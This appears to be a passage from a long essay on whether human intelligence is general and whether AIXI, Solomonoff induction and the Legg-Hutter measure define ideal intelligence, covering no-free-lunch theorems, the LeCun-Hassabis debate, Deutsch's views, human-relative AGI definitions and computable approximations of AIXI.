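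*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses a slightly larger example. Every morning for three days, someone guesses whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only whether it was tasty on earlier days. There are 128 possible methods of guessing and eight possible histories. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Across all eight histories, a person who expects the past to continue therefore makes as many mistakes as a person who expects the reverse.

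All of this depends on giving every history equal weight. If all eight strings are equally likely, the first two bits contain no information about the third, so equal weighting amounts to assuming that nobody can learn anything. If instead each bit matches the one before it 90% of the time, "repeat the second bit" is right 90% of the time and the opposite rule is right 10% of the time. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems? (2020)* gives the general result that a learning method does well to the extent that it is aligned with the real world.

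Wolpert agreed that some methods work better than others in practice, but he denied that anyone could prove, without assumptions about the world, that their favourite method would be one of the better ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert needed to justify the equal weights and never did.

A weaker result, which doesn't depend on weights, is that in most standard settings every fixed rule for turning data into conclusions does badly in some situation where another rule does well. Every learner must therefore have a bias, meaning assumptions that suit it to some worlds and not to others. This doesn't prevent a learner from doing well at the tasks people care about, which all come from one fairly regular world, or from learning new ones.

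Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that the theorems cover only formal rules, and that everyday human reasoning may have informal parts that no rule captures. Relying on this exemption would be risky, because if a computer could in principle simulate a brain, then the brain also follows a rule when it turns a lifetime of data into conclusions, and it has a bias like any other learner.

### LeCun and Hassabis

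In December 2025 two leading AI researchers argued in public about whether human intelligence is general at all, an exchange described in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its generality is an illusion. Among other examples, he said people play chess badly because they can't hold enough positions in memory to search the tree of moves.

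Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he held that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and that such a system could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. As for chess, he found it amazing that people with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented it at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

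LeCun appealed to the no-free-lunch theorems in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation in the journal Dædalus, and joked that if people had general intelligence, nobody could buy a $30 gadget that beats them at chess. He makes his case most fully in a paper with three co-authors, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). It answers Hassabis that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which he and his co-authors think is far from obvious, real people have limited time, memory and attention. People can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and they feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

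People can certainly learn only a tiny fraction of all possible rules. A rule that gives a yes or no for every combination of 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10^30 entries, and most such rules have no description much shorter than the full list. Neither a brain nor all the computers on Earth could store one of these, so this limit doesn't show that people are more specialised than anything else. Nearly all of these rules also have no pattern, so nobody has much reason to learn them.

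Goldfeder and colleagues also say that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest human chess player, is good at chess only by human standards. That is true, but generality is about how many things people can learn, not how well they can do any one of them. A person who plays chess, cooks and keeps accounts, all rather badly, is more general than Deep Blue. They argue more convincingly that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. This is strong evidence against being good at everything at once, but weaker evidence against being able to learn each new task when it comes up.

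Goldfeder and colleagues would like AI researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to outdo people at anything people can do and also learn useful tasks that people can't. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills, and they don't define "useful". They concede a good deal to Hassabis here, since he was defending the ability to learn new things. Their remaining disagreement with him is about whether human learning has limits. They think people adapt superbly to the kinds of tasks that mattered in human evolution and poorly to many others.

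### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of the theory of quantum computation, calls people "universal explainers". According to Fourmilab's review of his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he means that people can in principle explain everything, either by continuing to guess and criticise or by building whatever tools they need.

Deutsch (2019) draws one of his arguments in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* from the theory of computation. He reasons that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can emulate any other. Human brains can therefore think anything that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could, limited only by speed and memory, which technology can equalize.

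Being universal in this sense does not require understanding. Given enough memory, the chip in LeCun's $30 gadget is universal too, and nobody thinks the gadget can explain anything. A person with pencil and paper could carry out the steps of any program, including one that designs a drug, without understanding the drug or being able to invent the program. At one step per second, a computation of a trillion steps would also take more than 30,000 years. The person could use a computer to speed it up, but then the computer would be carrying out the steps instead of the person.

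Deutsch's argument relies only partly on universality. He also thinks people are special because they create explanations by making guesses and then criticising them, and that Bayesian updating can't supply the guesses. But the universality of computation gives no reason to believe that human guessing can reach every explanation. Evidence for that has to come from what people have managed to explain.

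He also denies that anyone can test for generality the way one tests software. In The Decoder's *True general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says we know that people are general intelligences by telling their story, in particular how they choose their own motivations. If he is right, general intelligence will be very hard to specify, because a specification has to settle whether a system is generally intelligent even when nobody knows its story.

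### What people have managed, and where they fail

Humans can do many things that never helped a hunter-gatherer leave more descendants. Deutsch mentions, in an essay on the Oxford Martin School website, that people can travel into space and back unharmed, predict a meteor strike, and cool objects to a billionth of a degree above absolute zero. Mathematicians prove theorems about infinite sets, and in the 1990s chemists designed HIV drugs to fit the shape of one of the virus's enzymes. Goldfeder and colleagues could say that these feats draw on abilities that evolution did favour, such as planning and spatial reasoning, but it is odd to call abilities "specialised" if they are broad enough to extend to enzymes and infinite sets.

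A list of problems that people have solved has a selection effect, however, because it can't include any that people are unable to think of. This is the best point in the argument about blind spots. Still, people have found many of their blind spots. Goldfeder and colleagues cite echolocation as something that animals do and people can't do well, and engineers who knew of this limitation built sonar.

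Human reasoning also goes wrong in systematic ways. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a fictional woman, Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. About 85% of the students they asked thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Goldfeder and colleagues suggest that such habits of reasoning often made sense in the conditions people evolved in and cause errors in modern ones. The error is too common for people to be approximately ideal reasoners in everyday life. It is weaker evidence against open-endedness, since people also worked out the axioms of probability that show it is an error.

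### The person or the culture

Few adults can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, but a ten-year-old can do it with pencil and paper, using a method that took mathematicians centuries to develop. No single person knows how to build a 747. So it isn't obvious whether the general reasoner is a person, a person with an education and tools, or a whole society.

Deutsch argues that for hundreds of thousands of years people had brains capable of creative thought but invented almost nothing. He attributes this to cultures that survived by being copied faithfully, whose members raised children not to want to do things differently. Others might attribute it to the lack of writing or the small number of people. On any of these explanations, a capable brain is not enough for spaceflight. Culture isn't enough either, since no chimpanzee raised in a human home has learned to read a physics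 textbook.

Individuals seem to be broadly competent, provided that other people have taught them. But the evidence that human reasoning is open-ended comes almost entirely from groups that write things down, criticise each other and build instruments over many generations. An individual contributes the ability to join this work at nearly any point after a few years of study.

But counting tools as part of human ability without restriction leads to absurd results. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that people could then reach superintelligent performance on any task by building a superintelligence and asking it.

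### People and explicit formal methods

In the 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote a program called the General Problem Solver. It could work on any problem that a user described as a search, with a way to check whether a proposed solution was good. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun says its designers hadn't realised that such searches are usually intractable, as the search for a perfect chess move is. Programs with narrower aims have done much better, and some are far better than people at their particular tasks.

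An automated theorem prover takes axioms and a conjecture and searches for a chain of logical steps that connects them. In 1996, after about eight days of searching, William McCune's program EQP solved the Robbins problem, an algebra question that mathematicians had failed to answer for about 60 years. A prover can search without rest and never skips a step, but people had thought of the question and written it as a few short equations, and McCune had chosen settings that kept the search manageable.

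Planners are programs that work out sequences of actions. In an example Chapman gives on Meaningness, a robot that can move one block at a time has to put a red block on a green one and the green one on a blue one. If it starts by putting red on green, it gets stuck. Chapman's planner built up a plan by adding constraints on the order of actions, and he proved that it would find a plan whenever one existed. Planners beat people when there are many constraints and all of them are known, but someone must first list every action and its effects. Designing the planner took Chapman a year of false starts, and he succeeded when he restated the problem in a branch of logic he happened to have studied.

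Chapman and his colleague Phil Agre then spent a couple of years watching people do things, to find out how they act sensibly even though planning is NP-complete. They concluded that people mostly solve a different problem. Someone scrambling eggs doesn't need a detailed plan, because they can look in the pan and see what to do next. People also arrange their kitchens and their days so that hard planning problems seldom arise. This approach sometimes fails, and it would work very badly for scheduling an airline's crews.

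A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts. Arrows run to each fact from the ones that directly influence it, and each fact has a small table of probabilities. Listing a separate probability for every combination of 30 yes-or-no facts takes about a billion numbers, but a network where no fact has more than three direct influences needs at most 240. When a doctor enters symptoms and test results, a program using the network can combine them while accounting for how rare a disease is, which people often forget to do. However, a person usually has to choose which facts to include, and either a person or a learning program with plenty of data has to supply the arrows and the numbers.

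Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe a similar division of labour in machine learning. They argue that many standard learning algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that contains the bias every learner needs. The algorithm makes good use of whatever model it gets, but the user has to find a suitable one. In all these cases, the formal method does better once the problem is in the right form, and people have traditionally put it into that form. AI systems now do part of that job. Genewein and colleagues mention a single batch of hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, many written in a language that a computer can check.

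### Humans as the yardstick

There is no agreed theory of general intelligence, so many definitions of AGI refer to people instead. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls humans the only existing example of general intelligence and defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard classification of what intelligence tests measure, and gives each 10% of the total score. The abilities include general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing and long-term memory storage. A score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

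The definition compares a system with one person, so the system doesn't need the combined skills of every expert. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of AGI definitions, approves of this precise reference group and of the century of test design behind the scores. It also calls the definition ambiguous about whether performing well when prompted is enough.

A more basic problem with the definition as a specification is that general intelligence does not require a full score, just as it does not require ideal reasoning. A blind mathematician is plainly a general reasoner but would score well below 100%, because visual processing counts for ten points.

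Psychologists found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and they called the common factor general intelligence, or *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to this work. The finding may not apply to machines, because it describes differences between people, who all have much the same kind of brain. GPT-5, for instance, scored full marks in mathematics but zero for memory storage.

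Genewein and colleagues use a looser standard, under which an AGI performs at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. The blind mathematician can pass this test, but only because "most" leaves open which tasks count and how many an AGI may fail. People can also do more as textbooks and technology improve, so Genewein and colleagues tie AGI to the individual performance of people today. They count a system as superintelligent if it reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

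Goldfeder and colleagues reject human-relative definitions as inconsistent because, they argue, human intelligence isn't general. This seems too strict. For decades the metre was defined as the length of a particular metal bar in France, and the definition worked even though it didn't explain what length is. It had to include a temperature because metal expands when heated, much as Genewein and colleagues have to include a date. A human-relative definition can likewise give a standard for judging general intelligence without specifying how to build it.

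Genewein and colleagues also want a standard that doesn't depend on people, so they use the Legg-Hutter measure, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. Because the weights are unequal, one agent can score higher than another despite the no-free-lunch theorems.

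## AIXI as a complete formal definition of an ideal agent

AIXI gets the highest possible score on the Legg-Hutter measure because Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter derived the measure from the equations for AIXI. Hutter had introduced the agent in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, by combining decision theory with a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

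Hutter (2003) argues in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because nobody has stated exactly what problem a driver is solving. He thought that AI as a whole also lacked an exact problem statement, and he offered AIXI as a mathematical one. If he succeeded, AIXI defines ideal intelligence in roughly the way that Shannon's exhaustive search defined perfect chess play.

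### Predicting with every program

Solomonoff induction is a method for predicting the next symbol of a sequence. Each hypothesis is a computer program that prints a sequence. A program that is $\ell$ bits long starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit, so every extra bit halves the weight. Simple patterns have short programs. The weights therefore express Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. (The exact lengths depend on the programming language.)

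Suppose there were only three programs. "All zeros" is 3 bits long, "01 repeated" is 5 bits and "0001 repeated" is 7 bits. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/128, so the starting odds are 16:4:1. As the data come in, the reasoner drops every program whose output doesn't match, and the remaining programs keep their weights.

| Data so far | "All zeros" | "01 repeated" | "0001 repeated" | Probability that the next bit is 0 |
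|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 16 | 4 | 1 | 17/21 |
| 00 | 16 | dropped | 1 | 1 |
| 000 | 16 | dropped | 1 | 16/17 |
| 0001 | dropped | dropped | 1 | 1 |

This is Bayes' rule with likelihoods of 1 and 0. After 000, "all zeros" and "0001 repeated" fit the data equally well. The reasoner favors another zero only because the program for "all zeros" is four bits shorter, which gives it odds of 16 to 1. If the next bit is a 1, the reasoner switches at once to "0001 repeated".

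Solomonoff's actual method uses every program. Let $U$ be a universal computer, one that can run any program, and let $U(p)=x*$ mean that the output of program $p$ begins with the string $x$. The universal prior gives $x$ the weight

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)},$$

and the probability that the next bit is 0 is $M(x0)/M(x)$. The sum leaves out any program that merely adds unread bits to a shorter one, which keeps the total weight at 1 or less.

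Programs with a fixed output can handle chance, because a program can combine a statistical rule with a compressed record of how things turned out. For example, a program of about 470 bits, plus a fixed overhead, can print a typical series of 1,000 tosses from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *On the Computability of AIXI* that one can define the same prior as a mixture of probability distributions, including all the computable ones.

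### How many mistakes the method can make

Solomonoff proved a limit on the method's total error. Let $\mu$ be the true source of the data, and let $K(\mu)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. If $x_{<t}$ stands for the data before time $t$, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(M(0\mid x_{<t})-\mu(0\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\le\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)+c,$$

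where $c$ is a constant and the expectation is over data from the true source. The left side adds up squared errors over an infinite future, and the right side is finite. The predictions must therefore approach the true probabilities, and the only assumption is that the source is computable.

The reason is easiest to see when the truth is a single 1,000-bit program with no randomness. Count a mistake whenever the reasoner gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less. After each mistake, the reasoner drops at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at 1 or less and never falls below $2^{-1000}$, because the true program has that weight and never contradicts the data. So the reasoner can make at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the sequence is.

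When the source is random, even someone who knows its probabilities makes mistakes, and Hutter bounds how many more Solomonoff's method makes. Suppose that a biased coin has a 100-bit description, and that someone who knows the bias makes 10,000 wrong guesses. Under this bound, Solomonoff's method makes at most about 1,800 more. When the informed guesser has made a million mistakes, the bound on the excess is about 16,800, which is under 2% of that million.

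These guarantees are remarkable for a method that starts with no knowledge of its subject. But they don't limit when the mistakes occur, and the last of the 1,000 could come after a million years of perfect prediction. The method can also make a great many mistakes if the source has a very long description. And the guarantees only cover passive prediction, in which the predictions don't affect what happens next. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes Solomonoff's method as a formal but incomputable solution to all problems of this kind.

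### Adding actions and rewards

To turn a predictor into an agent, Hutter used a standard framework from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards. In each cycle the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many will land heads, keeping the coins if the guess is right. The action is the guess, the observation is how the coins land, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, but a good player would notice if the coins were biased and change the guess.

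A hypothesis is now a program that takes the agent's actions as input and prints observations and rewards. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write AIXI's choice at time $t$ in one line:

$$a_t^*=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\sum_{o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}\big[r_t+\cdots+r_{t+m}\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_{t+m})=o_1r_1\ldots o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

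The letters $a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for actions, observations and rewards, and $m$ is the number of further cycles the agent looks ahead. The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- The last sum is Solomonoff's prior with actions added. It takes one possible future and adds up the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ of all environment programs $q$ that would print exactly the agent's past experience followed by that future, given the agent's actions. Programs that contradict the past contribute nothing.
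- The square bracket is the total reward in that future.
- Each sum over $o$ and $r$ averages over what the environment might return at that point.
- Each "max" picks the best action at that point. The maxima and sums alternate because the agent will see the result of one action before it chooses the next.
- The "arg max" at the front returns the best current action itself, where a plain "max" would return its value.

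After every cycle, the agent adds the new observation and reward to its history and repeats the whole calculation. Nobody tells it what kind of environment it is in. The formula is the same whether it is playing chess or controlling a robot arm.

### Exploring without a rule for it

Any agent that learns by acting has to balance using what it knows against finding out more. Programmers often add a separate rule for this, such as taking a random action one time in ten. AIXI has no such rule, because its planning already accounts for what it could do later with information it gains now.

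Suppose that lever A always pays 0.5. Lever B either never pays, according to a 4-bit program, or pays 1 every time, according to a 6-bit program. The odds are 4 to 1 against B, so a single pull of it is worth only 0.2 on average. But an agent that tries B and gets nothing can go back to A. With $n$ rounds left, pulling A every time brings $0.5n$, while trying B first brings an expected

$$0.2\,n+0.8\times0.5\,(n-1)=0.6\,n-0.4,$$

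which is more than $0.5n$ when $n$ is greater than 4. With ten rounds left, the agent tries B, which raises its expected total from 5 to 5.6. With three rounds left, it stays with A. If it tries B and gets nothing, it never pulls that lever again. Genewein and colleagues contrast this behaviour with that of programs that get a bonus for anything new, whether or not the novelty is useful.

The example also shows that the horizon matters. Someone has to choose how far ahead the agent looks, or how quickly later rewards lose value, and Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that no choice is uniquely correct.

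### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began with an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned it into the formula

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward can't exceed 1, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. The limit on total reward removes the need for a separate horizon. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ makes an environment with a 10-bit program count 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

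Legg and Hutter tested the formula against intuition by ranking simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue also scores very low, because chess is only one environment among infinitely many and has a fairly long description. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher than both, and an agent that looks two steps ahead scores higher still. In one of their examples, a child can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. A learner that considers only the next reward rests at the bottom, except when it climbs by accident.

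They were less sure where people would rank. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses, so they thought people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor, which is used to justify the weights, as a basis for defining intelligence. Legg and Hutter defend its use by noting that intelligence tests already depend on it. Someone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 should say 10, even though the formula $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 for the fifth. They also point out that nobody can give infinitely many environments equal weight. This means the weights must eventually shrink, but not that they must halve with every bit. Halving is a reasonable convention, and an agent that ranks first under one set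 of weights may not rank first under another.

### The sense in which AIXI is optimal

AIXI has the highest expected reward of any agent when rewards are averaged over all computable environments, weighted by AIXI's own prior. This is true by construction, since its defining equation picks whichever action maximises that average.

AIXI can do terribly in a particular environment. Hutter gives an example of two environments in which the agent's first action leads permanently to heaven, where every reward is 1, or to hell, where every reward is 0. Action 1 leads to heaven in one environment, and action 0 does in the other. An agent can't tell beforehand which environment it is in, so no agent can do well in both. If the program for one environment is a single bit shorter, AIXI takes the action that leads to heaven there, and if it is in the other environment, it goes to hell.

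Legg and Hutter think that a definition of intelligence should allow for bad luck. They imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each one, "Yes or No?" Anyone who says yes gets the note. An intelligent person will have learned to say yes by the thirteenth note, but on that round the questioner shoots anyone who does. Someone too dim to have noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter think the intelligent person still chose well, and they put the other's survival down to luck.

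The guarantees are also weaker for agents than for predictors. Suppose that one of about a million codes, each 20 bits long, opens a lock. A predictor that guesses each bit of the correct code and is then shown the answer will make at most about 20 mistakes. An agent, including AIXI, may need more than a million attempts if it learns only whether each one worked. Hutter concluded that no agent could have error bounds like Solomonoff's. In 2003 he wrote that he expected the claim of AIXI's "universal optimality" to be true, but acknowledged that it was hard even to say what a proof should establish.

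Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is a weak property, since some very poor agents have it too. He also proved that if some agent can learn to do as well as possible in every environment of a class, then so can a Bayesian agent whose hypotheses are exactly the environments in that class. Such agents exist for many standard classes of problems, such as repeated games and slot machines with unknown odds.

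But AIXI doesn't always learn to act well, even given unlimited time. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) cites a 2011 theorem showing that for every agent that acts without randomness, there is a computable environment in which its expected reward keeps falling short of the best possible by almost a quarter of the full range, however long it has been learning. An agent that stops exploring when exploration no longer seems worthwhile can miss something good that it would have found later. Stopping may well have been the right choice by the agent's own estimates, and AIXI is guaranteed to be optimal only in that sense.

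### Why no computer can run it

Calculating the universal prior requires identifying which programs print the data. A computer can take turns running all programs, a few steps at a time, and add a program's weight to the total when its output matches, so that the total rises towards the true value. But a program that has printed nothing after a billion steps might still print the data later, or it might run forever. Turing proved that no general method can tell these cases apart, so the computer cannot determine how close its total is to the true value.

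Computer scientists call a quantity limit computable if some program produces a series of estimates that eventually settle on the right value, even if nobody can tell when they have. Solomonoff's predictions are limit computable, but Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI, as originally defined for an unlimited future, is not. They consider this important because an ideal that no program can approach would be useless as a guide to research.

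Ties are one cause of the difficulty. If two actions are equally good, either will do, but a computer comparing estimates of their value can't rule out a small difference between them. Leike and Hutter avoid this problem by accepting any action within a small margin of the best. They also replace the original formula for an unlimited future, which assumes that the agent survives for ever, with one that doesn't. The resulting agent is limit computable and nearly optimal.

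Hutter deliberately ignored computing time when he defined AIXI. In his example, a message is encrypted with a public key that is the product of two large prime numbers. AIXI could learn to read such messages from very little experience, because a program that finds the primes by trying every possibility is short, and AIXI gives short programs high weight. A real computer might need longer than the age of the universe to run that program. Hutter's theory is simple because it separates how much an agent has to observe from how much it has to compute, but much of what makes problems hard for people and machines is the computation.

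### Early approximations

Hutter's own computable version, AIXItl, limits the length of programs to $l$ and the time they may take to choose each action to $t$. Each candidate program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward. A bad program could be selected because its estimate is too high, so AIXItl first searches all proofs up to a fixed length and keeps only the programs proven never to overestimate. In every cycle it runs all of these programs and takes the action with the highest estimate.

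In this sense AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that has such a proof. Each cycle takes about $t\times2^l$ steps. For programs of up to 800 bits, or a hundred characters of text, the factor $2^l$ is about 7 × 10^240, and the search for proofs takes even longer. A program can act well even when its estimates have no proof or only a very long one, just as a strong chess player often can't prove that a move is good. Hutter also admits that the guarantee leaves out such programs.

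Veness and colleagues built an agent that ran on an ordinary workstation. AIXI's planning was the first obstacle, because with 4 actions and 16 possible responses, looking ten steps ahead means considering 64^10 futures, or about 10^18. Their agent instead samples a few hundred futures, sampling more often from actions that have looked promising so far.

"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" replaces the set of all programs with a much smaller set of hypotheses for prediction. Each hypothesis is a tree that determines how many of the most recent bits matter for predicting the next one. For example, a tree might use only the last bit if it was 0, and the last two bits otherwise. A method called context tree weighting averages over all such trees up to a chosen depth, giving smaller trees more weight, and is fast enough to use in practice.

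The agent was tested on nine small problems without being told the rules. In one, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a pot of gold is behind the other. Opening the door to the gold gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1 and indicates the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. After listening once, opening the door that seems safe has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. If the agent hears the tiger on the same side twice, the probability that the other door is safe rises to 97% and the expected value of opening it to about 6.7. The agent had to learn from experience that it does better by listening more than once.

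With enough practice, the program came close to optimal play on eight of the nine problems. The ninth was a version of Pacman in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings, and the optimal strategy for it is unknown. The program did at least as well as two competing learning programs in every comparison, but it learned slowly. It needed about 500,000 turns to master noughts and crosses against an opponent who moved at random, and about 5 million for a version of poker with three cards.

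The agent also lost some of AIXI's elegance. It looked only 2 to 12 steps ahead, too few to reliably capture the value of new information, so the researchers had to add random exploration. In Pacman, the chance of a random move began at 99.99% and took about 69,000 moves to halve. The researchers also chose the tree depth, horizon and exploration schedule separately for each problem. The experiments showed that one could build a working agent from the theory, but people still had to make some of the choices that the theory was supposed to settle.

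### Later agents

More recent work has changed the design of the ideal agent. Self-AIXI, an agent from 2023, chooses the best next action by predicting how the environment will respond and what it will itself do later, rather than by planning a long series of actions. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that this resembles human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will eventually follow.

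Kim and Lee go further with AIQI, which has no model of the environment. It uses universal induction to predict directly how much reward will follow each action. It then takes the action with the highest prediction, except for a small fraction of the time, when it acts at random. They prove that its shortfall from the best possible reward eventually stays below any margin chosen in advance. The 2011 theorem rules out this guarantee for AIXI, but it doesn't apply to AIQI because AIQI sometimes acts at random.

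The proof requires the agent's hypotheses to include a correct account of the rewards it will get. This is hard to arrange because those rewards depend on the agent's behaviour, which in turn depends on its hypotheses. Kim and Lee meet the condition with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that consult the same device. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, favour such oracles partly because one is limit computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a related theory for agents that, unlike the original AIXI, are part of the world they reason about.

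Other researchers approximate the predictor with neural networks. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) describes networks trained on the output of programs run on universal computers, to expose them to a very wide range of patterns. The results suggest that networks trained this way can learn general prediction strategies. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) examines how robust such learned predictors are.

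### The end point of a scale

Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Legg, place AIXI at the end of a scale of machine intelligence that runs through human-level AGI and then superintelligence. They argue that researchers can study superintelligence from below, by extrapolating from current systems, or from above, by asking what no system could exceed. AIXI supplies the upper limit, including on how much any agent can learn from a given amount of data.

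AIXI is a learning algorithm, so its counterpart is a language model's architecture and training method. A finished model should be compared with AIXI after AIXI has received the same training data. A specialised method may still do better than AIXI on a particular set of tests, but on this view AIXI must eventually outperform it as the set grows towards all computable tasks.

They also concede that practical algorithms that scale up have been hard to find, and that simple approximations need rapidly growing computing power for steady gains. Universal AI theory hasn't been the main driver of modern AI, although they think it gives some support to training large models to predict text. They expect that engineers may build superintelligence before anyone unifies the theory with practice. They accept that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems meant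 to be useful in our world.

AIXI is at the top of the scale, but the scale has no other reference points. Genewein and colleagues define AGI and superintelligence by comparison with people, and nobody knows what people would score. The scale therefore doesn't show how far today's systems are from either.

### Standard, specification or procedure

No computer of any finite speed could finish calculating AIXI's choices, so AIXI is not a procedure or, strictly speaking, even an unbounded solution. Shannon's search is an unbounded solution because it would finish on a fast enough computer. So is AIXItl, but for the narrower problem of matching the best program that stays within given limits and whose estimates can be proved.

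Unlike the theory of perfect chess, the Legg-Hutter measure grades imperfect agents. It therefore gives defenders of the law view the measure of closeness to the ideal that they need. The chess program that always resigns on move ten would get little credit, since the measure counts rewards and not how often an agent's actions match the ideal ones. The main practical weakness is that nobody can compute the score exactly. Legg (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, began to examine whether an approximation could serve as a working test. Any such test can only sample a finite number of environments.

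The equation specifies AIXI exactly, given a horizon, a programming language and a rule for breaking ties. It doesn't specify general intelligence, because the theory doesn't include a threshold that separates agents that count as generally intelligent, including people, from those that don't.

Legg and Hutter say they don't care how an agent works inside, as long as it performs well in a wide range of environments. They would have to give Blockhead the highest score if its lookup table were good enough. AIXI itself amounts to a lookup table, though an infinite one, because it assigns an action to every possible history. Hutter's equation defines every entry, but nobody can complete the calculation.

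That is still a considerable achievement, and it partly answers Chapman's complaint that formal methods begin only after someone has supplied the hypotheses. AIXI's hypotheses include every computable environment, so nobody has to think of the right one in advance. But including them all also makes AIXI impossible to run. The owner of a failing business has time to look into perhaps five explanations and can't follow a method that requires considering every computable one.

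## Where AIXI fails as a specification

Even with unlimited computing time, AIXI's equation does not define a single agent until someone makes certain choices, such as which programming language to use when measuring the length of programs.

In the example with three programs, a reasoner who had seen 000 gave another 0 a probability of 16/17, because "all zeros" took 3 bits and "0001 repeated" took 7. Suppose a second language has a short command for "0001 repeated" and needs 7 bits for "all zeros". The starting odds for "all zeros", "01 repeated" and "0001 repeated" are then 1:4:16. After the same data, 000, the same formula leaves "all zeros" and "0001 repeated" at odds of 1 to 16, so the probability of another 0 is 1/17.

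### A constant difference

The standard reply is that switching languages lengthens programs by at most a constant, because any universal language can run programs written in any other through an interpreter of fixed length. If the interpreter is 1,000 bits long, no program grows by more than 1,000 bits, so the upper bound on mistakes in predicting a sequence rises by at most 1,000. In the small example, if the true sequence is all zeros, the reasoner with the second language wrongly predicts a 1 after 000 but is right from then on.

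Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, replies that the constant is harmless only if people fix the two languages before collecting the data. The difference per bit then shrinks towards nothing as the data grow. If they fix the data first and then choose the languages, the difference can be as large as they like, since a language can have a very short command for any string. The owner of a failing business, for example, already has three years of accounts before choosing a language.

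*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that the reply about languages doesn't combine well with a common defence against the objection that Solomonoff's method is uncomputable, which is that people can use computable approximations. The reply about languages depends on the method's long-run behaviour, which no computable approximation shares.

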